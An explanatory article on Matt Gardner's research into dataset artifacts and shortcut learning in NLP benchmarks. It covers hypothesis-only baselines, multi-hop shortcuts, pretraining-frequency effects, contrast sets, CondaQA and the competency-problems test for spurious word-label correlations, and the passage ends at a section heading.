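# Matt Gardner on dataset artifacts, shortcuts and the robust evaluation of language models

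## Why does Gardner think benchmark scores overstate what models can do?

Matt Gardner, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, has argued in talks and in papers with many co-authors that a high score on a test of language understanding proves less than it seems to. Models can achieve such a score by using accidental patterns in the test data. Gardner studied for his PhD under Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, then joined the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. On his home page, he describes himself as the original author of AllenNLP, a software toolkit for NLP research, and as co-host with Waleed Ammar of the podcast *NLP Highlights*. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Matt Gardner 0001*, also lists Microsoft Semantic Machines, where he worked by 2022.

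### Artifacts and shortcuts

In the 2010s, NLP researchers usually collected thousands of examples, each with a gold label (the answer that the dataset treats as correct), then trained a model on most of them and held back the rest as a test set. When the test examples are drawn at random from the same collection as the training examples, researchers call the test set i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". An i.i.d. test can expose a model that has only memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on an accidental pattern in them, because the same pattern turns up in the test examples.

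SNLI, a 2015 dataset for natural language inference, shows how such patterns arise. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). Crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. People who write hundreds of these fall into habits. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any caption about an activity, and many captions described dogs, so "cat" made an easy contradiction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" were among the words most strongly associated with the contradiction label.

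A pattern like this, which comes from the way people collected the data and helps predict the label without the intended skill, is a dataset artifact. The link between "cat" and "contradiction" is a spurious correlation, one that a model should not rely on. The rule "if the hypothesis mentions a cat, answer contradiction" is a shortcut. Researchers dispute which correlations are spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

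To see how far shortcuts could go, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without a premise, but the classifier still got 67% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. None of the five words most indicative of contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradiction examples, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues.

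They then split the test set into the examples this classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and tested three full models that were given the premises as well. The best of them scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. It had learned a good part of the task, since a model that relied on the hypothesis alone in the same way as the classifier would have got nearly all the hard examples wrong. But its score on the hard examples was well below its overall score, which overstated how much it had learned.

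Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) examined SNLI-style data written by language models. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the original SNLI scored 0.72 on SNLI's own examples and 0.88 on those written by GPT-4. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still reports that "not", "nobody" and "never" predict the contradiction label.

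### What a convincing test of reading would need

In *How will we know when machines can read?*, from a November 2019 workshop on machine reading in Hong Kong, Gardner (2019) began with the postulate that an entity understands a passage if it can answer arbitrary questions about it. *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the same workshop, defends this as a sufficient but not necessary condition for understanding, since there are other ways to show understanding.

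The word "arbitrary" carries most of the weight. A dataset in which every question paraphrases one sentence of the passage samples a thin slice of what one could ask, and success on it is poor evidence about the remainder. Gardner's slides list what was missing or barely covered: the order and duration of events, the scope of negation, the entities that a text keeps referring back to, and the unstated consequences of what it reports. (If Bill loves Mary and Mary gets sick, a reader knows that Bill is sad.)

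Gardner wanted the test to use open questions and rejected multiple choice and natural language inference. The wrong options that people write carry their own biases, and when there are only a few possible answers, a weak clue is often enough to pick the right one. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) add in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* that anyone can turn an inference example into a question with the answers yes, no and maybe, but most questions cannot be turned into inference examples without losing information.

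In his talk, Gardner called the traditional supervised paradigm "broken" for high-level language tasks with large datasets, because "we're fitting artifacts". He argued that tests should therefore use hidden data from a different distribution than the training data, and that researchers should build some test sets with no training set at all. But the test data must still be close enough to the training data that a model could reasonably be expected to generalize. That condition is hard to meet, because a model that fails on unfamiliar data may lack the skill or may just not have been trained on that kind of text, and the score alone doesn't separate the two. The slides give no rule for how close the data must be.

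*ORB* (Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Open Reading Benchmark, an evaluation server that tests one model on many datasets at once. It began with seven, including SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) and Quoref (questions that depend on what a pronoun or name refers to). Artifacts usually belong to one dataset, so a model that relies on them should not do well on all seven. The server places no limits on training. The team also generated altered questions automatically, for example by swapping a name so that the passage no longer held an answer, and kept only the kinds of alteration where at least 90% of a sample were sound.

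Dua and colleagues' baseline, a version of the language model BERT with added arithmetic operations, did badly even though it had trained on all seven datasets. It gave exactly the right answer to 68% of the questions in the first version of SQuAD and 19% of those in DROP. It scored almost zero on the altered questions with no answer, as one would expect from a model that always picks a phrase from the passage. The low scores on the ordinary questions are weaker evidence for Gardner's thesis, because only the altered questions tested a shift in distribution. Dua and colleagues also suspected that SQuAD had dominated the training, so the low scores on ordinary questions may reflect a training problem more than a reliance on shortcuts.

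### How shortcuts get into reading tests

In the companion paper, Gardner and colleagues trace most shortcuts in reading comprehension to a few causes. One is word overlap. Workers who look at the passage while writing a question tend to reuse its words, so a model can find the answer in the sentence that resembles the question. Another is that the passage may contain only one candidate answer. If a question begins "What year" and the passage contains one year, a model can ignore the rest of the question. Underlying both causes is the small number of possible answers. Even when a model may pick any phrase from the passage, Gardner and colleagues estimate that only around a hundred are realistic options, and a model that guesses well at likely answers has far fewer to choose from.

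Gardner and colleagues go through ten remedies, and most of them have a catch.

- **Separating the question writer from the passage.** In the dataset DuoRC, workers wrote questions from one summary of a film, and the model must answer from a different summary. This cuts word overlap. Better still are questions from people who really wanted to know the answer, but few researchers have access to those.
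- **Allowing "no answer".** A model can then no longer assume that the passage holds the answer, an assumption which the paper blames for most existing shortcuts. But if workers read the passage while they invent unanswerable questions, they leave new patterns behind.
- **Free-form answers.** When the answer need not be a phrase from the passage, the model has no short list to search. The difficulty moves to the grading, because nobody had a good automatic way to mark free text. Gardner and colleagues thought that a solution would make much of the other advice unnecessary.
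- **Minimal question pairs.** In ROPES, a dataset about causes and effects, workers changed a question as little as possible so that its answer changed: "Which city would have more trees?" became "Which city would have fewer trees?"

The two questions in each pair have different answers, so a model that always picks the city the passage mentions first will get one of them wrong. According to the paper, the method doesn't suit every kind of question. A model can also get both questions right about half of the time without reading the passage, by switching cities when it sees the word "fewer". Contrast sets, which Gardner and many collaborators published the following year, extend the same idea to other tasks.

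The paper also recommends adversarial construction, in which workers write questions that an existing model gets wrong, but warns that this can introduce its own biases.

### Multi-hop questions that need only one hop

Another possible remedy is to write harder questions, such as multi-hop questions, whose answers require facts from several places. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, consists mostly of questions written to need two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its main setting, a model receives ten paragraphs for each question, the two needed ones (called "gold") and eight distractors. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019), which Gardner co-wrote, tested whether the questions require both gold paragraphs.

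They built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It processed each of the ten separately, producing an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest such score. This model reached 67.1 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the gold answer on which 100 is perfect. The best competing model in their comparison, which could combine paragraphs, reached 69.8.

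One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve was established to protect. The reader is meant to work out that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find the bonobo's old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without identifying the reserve.

People also scored well without all the evidence. On 200 "bridge" questions, where one paragraph leads to the other, participants scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 with one of the gold paragraphs removed. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because of weak distractors, as with the bonobo, and 26 contained redundant facts that a reader could ignore. Eight were ordinary one-step questions, and the remaining four had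 faulty annotations. But the single-paragraph model was near chance on comparison questions that require two facts, such as which of two writers was born first.

The team tried to fix this with stronger distractors. They used the model itself to select, from 50 candidate paragraphs, the eight most likely to mislead it, and its score fell to 46.8. After retraining on similar distractors, its score rose back to 60.1, even though it still had no way to combine paragraphs. This shows that the competing models' scores could not count as evidence of multi-hop reasoning, which is the claim Gardner's argument requires, though it doesn't prove that those models took the shortcut.

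Those models are long obsolete. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) describes the performance of language models on HotpotQA as remarkable, and researchers have moved on to datasets designed with the 2019 problem in mind. *MuSiQue* (2021), for instance, builds its questions from single-hop ones and keeps the combinations that appear to require every step. But the scores of newer models are also in doubt. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) still list clues from a single document and matching by type among the shortcuts that inflate multi-hop scores. They add that a large language model may have learned the answer in training and not need the passage, which hardly mattered for the models of 2019. Their dataset replaces real entities with counterfactual ones to prevent this.

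*REALHOP* (2026) adapts the withheld-paragraph test by deleting the evidence for one step and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. It also argues, consistent with the 2019 retraining result, that added noise can make a benchmark harder without making it any better at showing whether a model depends on the evidence. *Omanic* (2026) tests the individual steps, using 967 four-step questions with a gold answer for every step, because a model can get the final answer right even when it fails an earlier step.

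### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Memory raises a difficulty that Gardner's 2019 talk did not address. A large language model first trains on a huge amount of general text (pretraining). It may then be tested with only a few worked examples in its prompt and no training set, so the artifacts of a particular training set can't affect its score. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, again including Gardner, asked whether the pretraining text can affect scores in the same way.

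They chose arithmetic, where the rule is the same for every number. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 as on 24, however often each number occurs in its pretraining data. Checking this takes access to the data, so they used three models from the research group EleutherAI whose training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number occurs in it, ranked the numbers by that count, and defined the performance gap as

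Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

For multiplication and addition, the first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. The largest model, GPT-J-6B, gave these results:

| Task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gap Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
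| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

For the two conversions, the count is how often the number appears together with its time unit. The gap vanished when converting decades to years, which only means adding a zero. It was very large in multiplication, although even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they allow that other factors may explain part of the correlation. Common numbers may be easier to multiply, for example, because they tend to be small or round. Size can't fully explain the correlation, though, since accuracy on 24 and on 23 differed by more than 20 points. They recommend that nobody claim a model can reason on the basis of a benchmark score without checking that score against the pretraining data. Earlier checks looked for long word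 sequences shared between test and training text, so they would have missed an effect that shows up in counts of single numbers. In their view, the absence of an accuracy gap between common and rare numbers may be necessary for reasoning but would not prove it.

GPT-J-6B is small by today's standards, and its multiplication scores don't measure what current systems can do. Later work, mostly on factual recall, has also found that frequency affects models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.82 between how often the two parts of a fact occur together and how closely a simple linear formula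 approximates the model's internal processing of it. Unlike multiplication, though, recall should depend on exposure, so these results are better evidence that frequency affects performance than that models only appear to reason.

Both lines of work apply to questions that a model answers from memory in several steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could get this right merely because her name and "United States" often occur together, so the paper sets rules for excluding such cases. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers removed direct links of this kind.

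## What is a contrast set, and what did the first ten show?

A contrast set is a small group of examples that a person makes by editing one test example, usually so that the correct answer changes, as in ROPES's question pairs. A model passes only if it gets the whole group right. Gardner, Artzi and 24 colleagues set out the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which Gardner led. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models they tested did worse on the edited examples than on the original test for all ten.

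### The geometric argument

We can picture every possible input to a task as a point on a sheet of paper, marked with its correct label. For a hard task, the line between the labels has many bends. A dataset contains only some of these points, and if the collection method leaves whole regions empty, a much simpler line may separate the points it does contain.

The "cat" shortcut in SNLI depends on such a gap, because the word almost never appears in the dataset's entailment examples. An i.i.d. test set has the same gaps as the training set, and so would a second test set that researchers collected in the same way. A model that learned the simple decision boundary would therefore score well on both test sets.

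Language varies in too many ways for anyone to fill all the gaps in a test set. Gardner and colleagues instead choose individual test examples, which they call pivots, and add new examples in a small region around each one. If the true dividing line between labels runs close to the pivot, some of the new examples fall on the other side of it, and a model that has learned a simpler line will mislabel them.

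The formal definitions follow this picture. A boundary is usually a surface between regions, but text is discrete and has no room for a surface. The paper therefore defines a decision boundary as a division of all possible inputs into labels, which one can write as the set of all pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. Given a distance function d and a small number ε, the local decision boundary around a pivot x is

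{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

or every input close to x, together with its correct label. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, typically one in which y′ differs from y. If ŷ(x′) is the model's answer to x′, the model is consistent on C(x) when

ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x).

Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, and the reported figures include the pivot. Similar scores had been used before. In NLVR2, one of the ten datasets, a model must judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018), which introduced the dataset, already reported how often a model judged a sentence correctly for all of its image pairs.

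The geometry explains why the method should work, but nobody measures the distance d. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for d or for how to sample. They leave both to expert judgment, so "close" means whatever an expert considers a small edit. In NLVR2 that is often a single word, while one of the edited film reviews differs from its original in half a dozen phrases.

### Why one wrong answer fails the whole set

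Suppose an SNLI-style example has the premise "A dog is asleep on the porch" and the hypothesis "The animal on the porch is a cat", so the label is contradiction. Changing "dog" to "cat" in the premise changes the label to entailment, even though the hypothesis stays the same. A model that answers "contradiction" to every hypothesis about a cat gets the original right and the edited version wrong. Over any number of such pairs, its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%.

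A model that chose between the two labels by coin toss would also have 50% accuracy, but it would get both examples right a quarter of the time. Measuring consistency can therefore distinguish a model that follows an artifact from one that guesses. This works because the edit changes the label but leaves the artifact in place, which is why the paper recommends small edits.

### How to build one

People building a contrast set first list the abilities the dataset is supposed to test. They then take examples, called pivots, from its test set, edit each with one of those abilities in mind, and label the edited version. They edit without using a model, so that the examples don't reflect the quirks of one system.

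The paper's main example comes from NLVR2. In the original sentence, which is true, two chow dogs of similar color and pose are face to face in one of the images. Three edits change the sentence, one by replacing the dogs with cats, one by changing "two" to "three", and one by making the dogs different colors. A fourth keeps the sentence but replaces a photograph. All four new examples are false. A model that recognizes dogs facing each other but ignores their number will fail on the "three" example.

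For DROP, the editors knew of particular shortcuts. The most common answer to "How many" questions was 2, and questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the paragraph. They made three kinds of edits:

- They added a step of reasoning to the question.
- They inverted part of its meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest".
- They changed the order of events, either in the question or in the passage, or swapped the dates.

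### The results on ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues took a model at or near the state of the art, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on both the original test set and the edited examples. Most of these models were based on pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Task | Metric | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
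| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | Accuracy | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | Accuracy | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | Accuracy | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| English UD | Which word does a phrase belong to? | Attachment score | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim or oppose it? | Accuracy | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
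| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic over a passage | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | What does a pronoun or name refer to? | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a cause and effect to a new situation | Exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions from web searches | Accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Which answers about time are plausible? | Exact match | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

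The attachment score is the percentage of phrases that the parser linked to the right word, counting only the links that the edits changed. For DROP and Quoref, an answer counts toward consistency if its F1 is above 80.

The rows are hard to compare, as the paper warns, because the datasets differ in size, model and style of editing. Consistency also falls as sets get larger, even for a model that follows no artifact. NLVR2 has about two edits for each pivot. A model with accuracies of 76.4% on the pivots and 61.1% on the edits, whose mistakes were unrelated, would get all three examples right about 29% of the time (0.764 × 0.611²), which is close to the 30.1% reported. The same calculation for PERSPECTRUM gives 77%, and the reported figure is 78.8%. On these two datasets, the consistency scores therefore add little to the accuracies. PERSPECTRUM's accuracy also fell by less than 5 points,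 the smallest drop of the ten.

Dependency parsing is different. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" depends on "talks". When the editor changed that phrase to "with great urgency", it depended on "demanded" instead. Unrelated mistakes would have given a consistency of about 30%, but the parser's was 17.3%. The three scores imply that it got exactly one sentence right in 114 of the 150 pairs, as one would expect if it attached the phrase the same way both times.

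Gardner and colleagues' explanation is that the parser has a fixed preference for linking "with" to "demanded" or to "talks", and is hardly affected by what follows. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to reveal this, because the same combination of verb, noun and preposition seldom occurs twice. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark. But an annotator picked the 150 sentences by hand for their ambiguity, and they were difficult even before the edits. The parser scored 64.7% on them, compared with 79% for all prepositions in the original data.

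### Were the edited examples just harder?

A model might do worse on edited examples because they are harder or contain more errors. To check this on four of the datasets, team members answered at least 100 original questions and one edited version of each. Nobody answered questions they had edited themselves.

| Dataset | Humans, original | Humans, edited | Human loss | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
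| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The models lost more than the humans on all four, so difficulty can't explain the whole drop. It may explain a good part of the drop on Quoref, where the humans lost almost half as much as the model. Some of the Quoref edits made the questions more complex, for example by asking for the name of a person's father instead of the person's own name.

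The comparison leaves out DROP and MC-TACO, where model performance fell most (25.7 and 24.0 points). The omission matters most for DROP, because some of its edits deliberately added a step of reasoning, although the paper advises against introducing new challenges in a contrast set. The editors did base the extra steps on patterns in the training data, where questions about football games often had several steps and questions about wars and censuses did not.

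On 100 edited DROP questions, the model scored 67.5 F1 on those with an added step, 53.2 on those with an inverted meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events. If the added steps were the main cause of the drop, the model should have scored lowest on those questions. Swapping two dates doesn't obviously make a question harder for a person, so the low score on reordered events is better evidence of a shortcut. Without human scores, though, we can't tell how much of the 25.7-point drop comes from difficulty.

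The paper also notes that even if every edit is fair, a contrast set can show that a model's boundary is wrong near a pivot but not that it is right, because annotators can't label every nearby input. Consistency on the chosen edits is only an upper bound on how well the model does in the whole neighborhood. So the 78.8% on PERSPECTRUM doesn't establish that the model understands arguments, although the paper suggests that models already capture the abilities this dataset targets "relatively well". Regions far from every pivot also contain no test examples. Gardner and colleagues note that ordinary test sets and other kinds of challenge sets have the same limit.

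### Who should do the work

Gardner and colleagues have the people who made a dataset write its contrast set. The creators know which abilities they meant to test, and Gardner and colleagues doubt that they could easily explain this to crowd workers. Automatic rules can produce paraphrases, but a program that could reliably edit an example so that its correct answer changes would usually need to be able to do the task already.

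They also want authors to publish the contrast sets with the dataset. When someone adds them later, other researchers have already designed models around the dataset and drawn conclusions that may be wrong. Publishing them at the start commits the authors to a standard for success before they see how models do. The ten sets of 2020 don't meet this recommendation, since the team wrote them for datasets already in use. The team considers such late additions second best but still worth having.

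Making a contrast set takes little work compared with making a new dataset, so there is a strong case for asking authors to do it. For most of the datasets, an edit took between one and three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Three people wrote and checked the 947 DROP examples in about 16 hours. The film reviews took longer, about 70 hours for 588. Parsing was the slowest, at 10 to 15 minutes an example, because few sentences allow the required change and the annotator must redo part of the grammatical analysis each time.

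The argument from expertise is weaker for BoolQ. Its questions come from real web searches, and Gardner and his coauthors concede that the questions have no clear set of intended phenomena, so anyone building such a dataset has no list of phenomena to start from.

### CondaQA, a dataset with the contrasts built in

Two years later, Gardner helped make *CONDAQA*, a dataset that included contrasts from the start (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022). It has 14,182 questions about the implications of negated statements in Wikipedia passages. Each passage comes in four versions: the original, a paraphrase with the same meaning, a "scope edit" that changes what the negation applies to, and an "affirmative edit" that removes the negation.

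In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a musician's possessions except a guitar and a car. A scope edit changes the passage so that the guitar burns too, which changes the answer to a question such as whether he could play his guitar after the fire.

CondaQA's one departure from the 2020 advice is that crowd workers wrote the edits. The team used an exam to choose 36 workers and gave them more than 15 rounds of feedback over about seven months. This suggests that crowd workers can write the edits, but it also supports the claim that the authors' knowledge is hard to pass on.

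The best model, a question-answering system called UnifiedQA-v2-3B, reached 73.3% accuracy and 42.2% consistency over all four versions. Humans reached 91.9% and 81.6%. Ravichander and colleagues also looked at scope edits to passages for which the model had answered the original question correctly. The model was right 91% of the time when the edit left the answer unchanged, but only 63% of the time when the edit changed it. This gap is more informative than the overall score because it shows that the model often kept its old answer when it should have given a new one.

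### How later models did

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues ran the broadest re-test, covering eight of the ten sets, in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023). They left out NLVR2, which needs images, and parsing, where prompting didn't work well enough to report. For each task, they gave Flan-T5-11B an instruction and eight worked examples. Consistency was much higher than in 2020 on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but it was still low on every dataset except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, the ordinary score had improved but consistency had not. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't raise its consistency on any dataset.

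The IMDb contrast set is close to solved. The best model that Gupta and colleagues trained for the task got 95.7% of the edited reviews right, compared with 84.2% for BERT in 2020 and 93.9% for humans on a smaller sample that year.

The most useful recent figures come from *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), which tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the DROP contrast set and on CondaQA. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) added CondaQA results for small models. Tan and Blanco gave some of these models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a text contains a negation, a method from *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025).

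| Test | Model | Year | Standard score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN, trained on DROP | 2020 | 79.9 | 39.0 |
| DROP | Llama-3.3-70B | 2025 | 70.9 | 35.5 |
| DROP | o3-mini | 2025 | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| CondaQA | UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CondaQA | 2022 | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| CondaQA | o3-mini | 2025 | 72.4 | 45.9 |
| CondaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 2025 | 78.8 | 48.5 |
| CondaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 2026 | 58.9 | 14.8 |
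| CondaQA | RoBERTa-large, with negation training | 2026 | 68.0 | 33.4 |

The standard score is F1 for DROP and accuracy for CondaQA. The 2025 CondaQA figures come from the development set, and the accuracy figures cover only the unedited passages, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows. Still, consistency on CondaQA rose only a few points in three years, and both 2025 models scored more than 30 points below humans. On DROP, o3-mini beat the 2020 model by 14.5 points on consistency but only 4.4 points on F1. Llama did worse than the 2020 model on both measures, though it had seen only three worked examples, while the older model had trained on the whole dataset.

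There appear to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026 on any of the ten sets or on CondaQA. Results on other tests suggest that the 2025 figures no longer reflect how well such models handle negation. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on logic programs that required following a specified interpretation of negation. But *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was consistent across differently worded versions of the same logic question 86.6% of the time, and only 50% of the time when the question contained nested negations. Unlike CondaQA, neither test measures whether a model can work out what a negated statement in ordinary prose implies.

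Gill and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for DROP and CondaQA passages. Sixteen NLP researchers judged its CondaQA edits slightly better than the human ones at following the guidelines. But all five models in the study were more consistent on the machine-written version of DROP than on the human one, and three of the five were more consistent on the machine-written version of CondaQA. The ranking also changed on CondaQA, where Llama-3.3-70B was the most consistent of the five on the human-written examples and the least consistent on the machine-written ones.

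## Is every correlation between a single word and a label spurious?

People who write contrast sets must already suspect which patterns in a dataset are artifacts. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner and colleagues proposed a general rule for identifying them. They argued that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. By this rule, even "amazing" is a spurious cue in a film review, just as "cat" is in SNLI.

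A task that meets this condition is a competency problem. Suppose we describe a text by a list of features, where x_i = 1 means that word i appears in it, and let y be one of two labels. The task is a competency problem if

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every i.

With three labels, as in SNLI, the figure is 1/3. The words still determine the label, but only through the way they combine.

Whether Gardner and colleagues call a correlation between a word and a label spurious depends on what the dataset is for. A review that contains "amazing" is more likely than not to be positive, and they grant that a system for sorting real reviews should use this. But the correlation comes from how often reviewers choose the word when they want to praise something. A competent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and would not decide on the word alone. Gardner and colleagues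 argue that if a dataset is meant to test whether a model understands how sentiment is expressed, the model must not be able to infer the label from that one word.

### Why more data does not remove the bias

The paper models annotators' habits as a process of discarding examples. It assumes an unbiased source in which a fraction f of examples contain word i, and half of those have label 1 (positive) and half have label 0 (negative). An annotator draws an example and normally keeps it. If it contains word i and has label 0, the annotator discards it with probability r and draws again.

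On any one draw, the chance of keeping an example with the word and label 1 is f/2. The chance of keeping one with the word and label 0 is (1 − r)f/2. Replacement draws come from the same source, so they don't change the ratio between the two. Among the examples in the finished dataset that contain the word, the expected share with label 1 is therefore

p(y = 1 | x_i) = (f/2) / (f/2 + (1 − r)f/2) = 1/(2 − r).

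With no bias (r = 0), this is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 when the annotator discards half of the unwanted examples, and to 1 when the annotator discards them all. The frequency f cancels out, so the formula is the same for rare and common words.

Suppose n examples in the dataset contain the word. The observed share with label 1, p̂, has mean p = 1/(2 − r) and variance p(1 − p)/n = (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). (The formula printed in the paper has an extra square.) As n grows, the variance shrinks towards zero but the mean stays at 1/(2 − r), so collecting more data from the same annotators measures their bias more precisely without reducing it.

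Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough approximation of how many kinds of bias affect a dataset, including bias from instructions that lead all the workers to use similar language. They don't claim that anyone writes examples the way the model describes.

### A test for artifacts

The model leads to a simple statistical test. If a word has no bias, its observed share p̂ should lie close to p₀, which is 0.5 for two labels. The test measures the distance in standard errors:

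z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

A dataset has thousands of words, and some will look biased by chance. The paper corrects for this by dividing its 1% significance level by the number of words. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, a word then needs a z of about 4.96. The share that counts as an artifact depends on how often the word occurs:

| Occurrences of the word | Threshold with two labels | Threshold with three labels |
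|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.748 | 0.567 |
| 1,000 | 0.578 | 0.407 |
| 10,000 | 0.525 | 0.357 |

In a task with two labels, a weak bias of r = 0.1 raises the expected share of one label from 0.5 to 0.526. The test will almost never detect this with 100 occurrences of the word, but will detect it more often than not with 10,000. The paper says that larger datasets deviate more from competency problems in the sense that the bias is easier to detect, although the correlation itself gets no stronger.

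Earlier studies had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a dataset with balanced labels amounts to ranking them by p̂. A word that occurs only once then ranks at the top, so researchers had to choose an arbitrary minimum frequency. The z-test accounts for frequency and identified far more artifacts in SNLI than such a ranking would suggest. "For" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These words are only slightly more common with one label than with the others, but they occur so often that chance can't explain the difference.

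However, even a small bias can be statistically significant in a dataset this large. A word can pass the test with a share of 0.36 where 0.33 would be unbiased, and a model that relied on that word alone would gain almost nothing. It matters more whether models learn correlations this weak.

### Do models pick up weak correlations?

To find out, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models two inputs for each word, one with the word as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and one with an empty premise and the word as the hypothesis. They averaged the probability the model gave each label over the two inputs. For each label, they then compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest.

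| Training data | Label | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 |

RTE is an older inference dataset with about a hundredth as much data as SNLI, which the paper gives as the likely reason for the smaller difference. The models had clearly learned the correlations in SNLI, but the paper warns that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence. When "nobody" is the only input, it is the only evidence a model has, so a leaning towards contradiction is unsurprising. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would still lean that way if the rest of the sentence supported a different label.

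The Dataset Cartography method sorts training examples by how a model's predictions on them change during training. Examples are called "ambiguous" if the predictions keep changing, and earlier work had found that models trained only on these generalize better. Gardner and colleagues ran their test on the ambiguous part of SNLI, after balancing its labels, and on a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous examples had far fewer artifacts, including weak ones. This fits their argument, but ambiguous examples are probably also harder in other ways, so the better generalization may have another cause.

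### Where would balancing stop?

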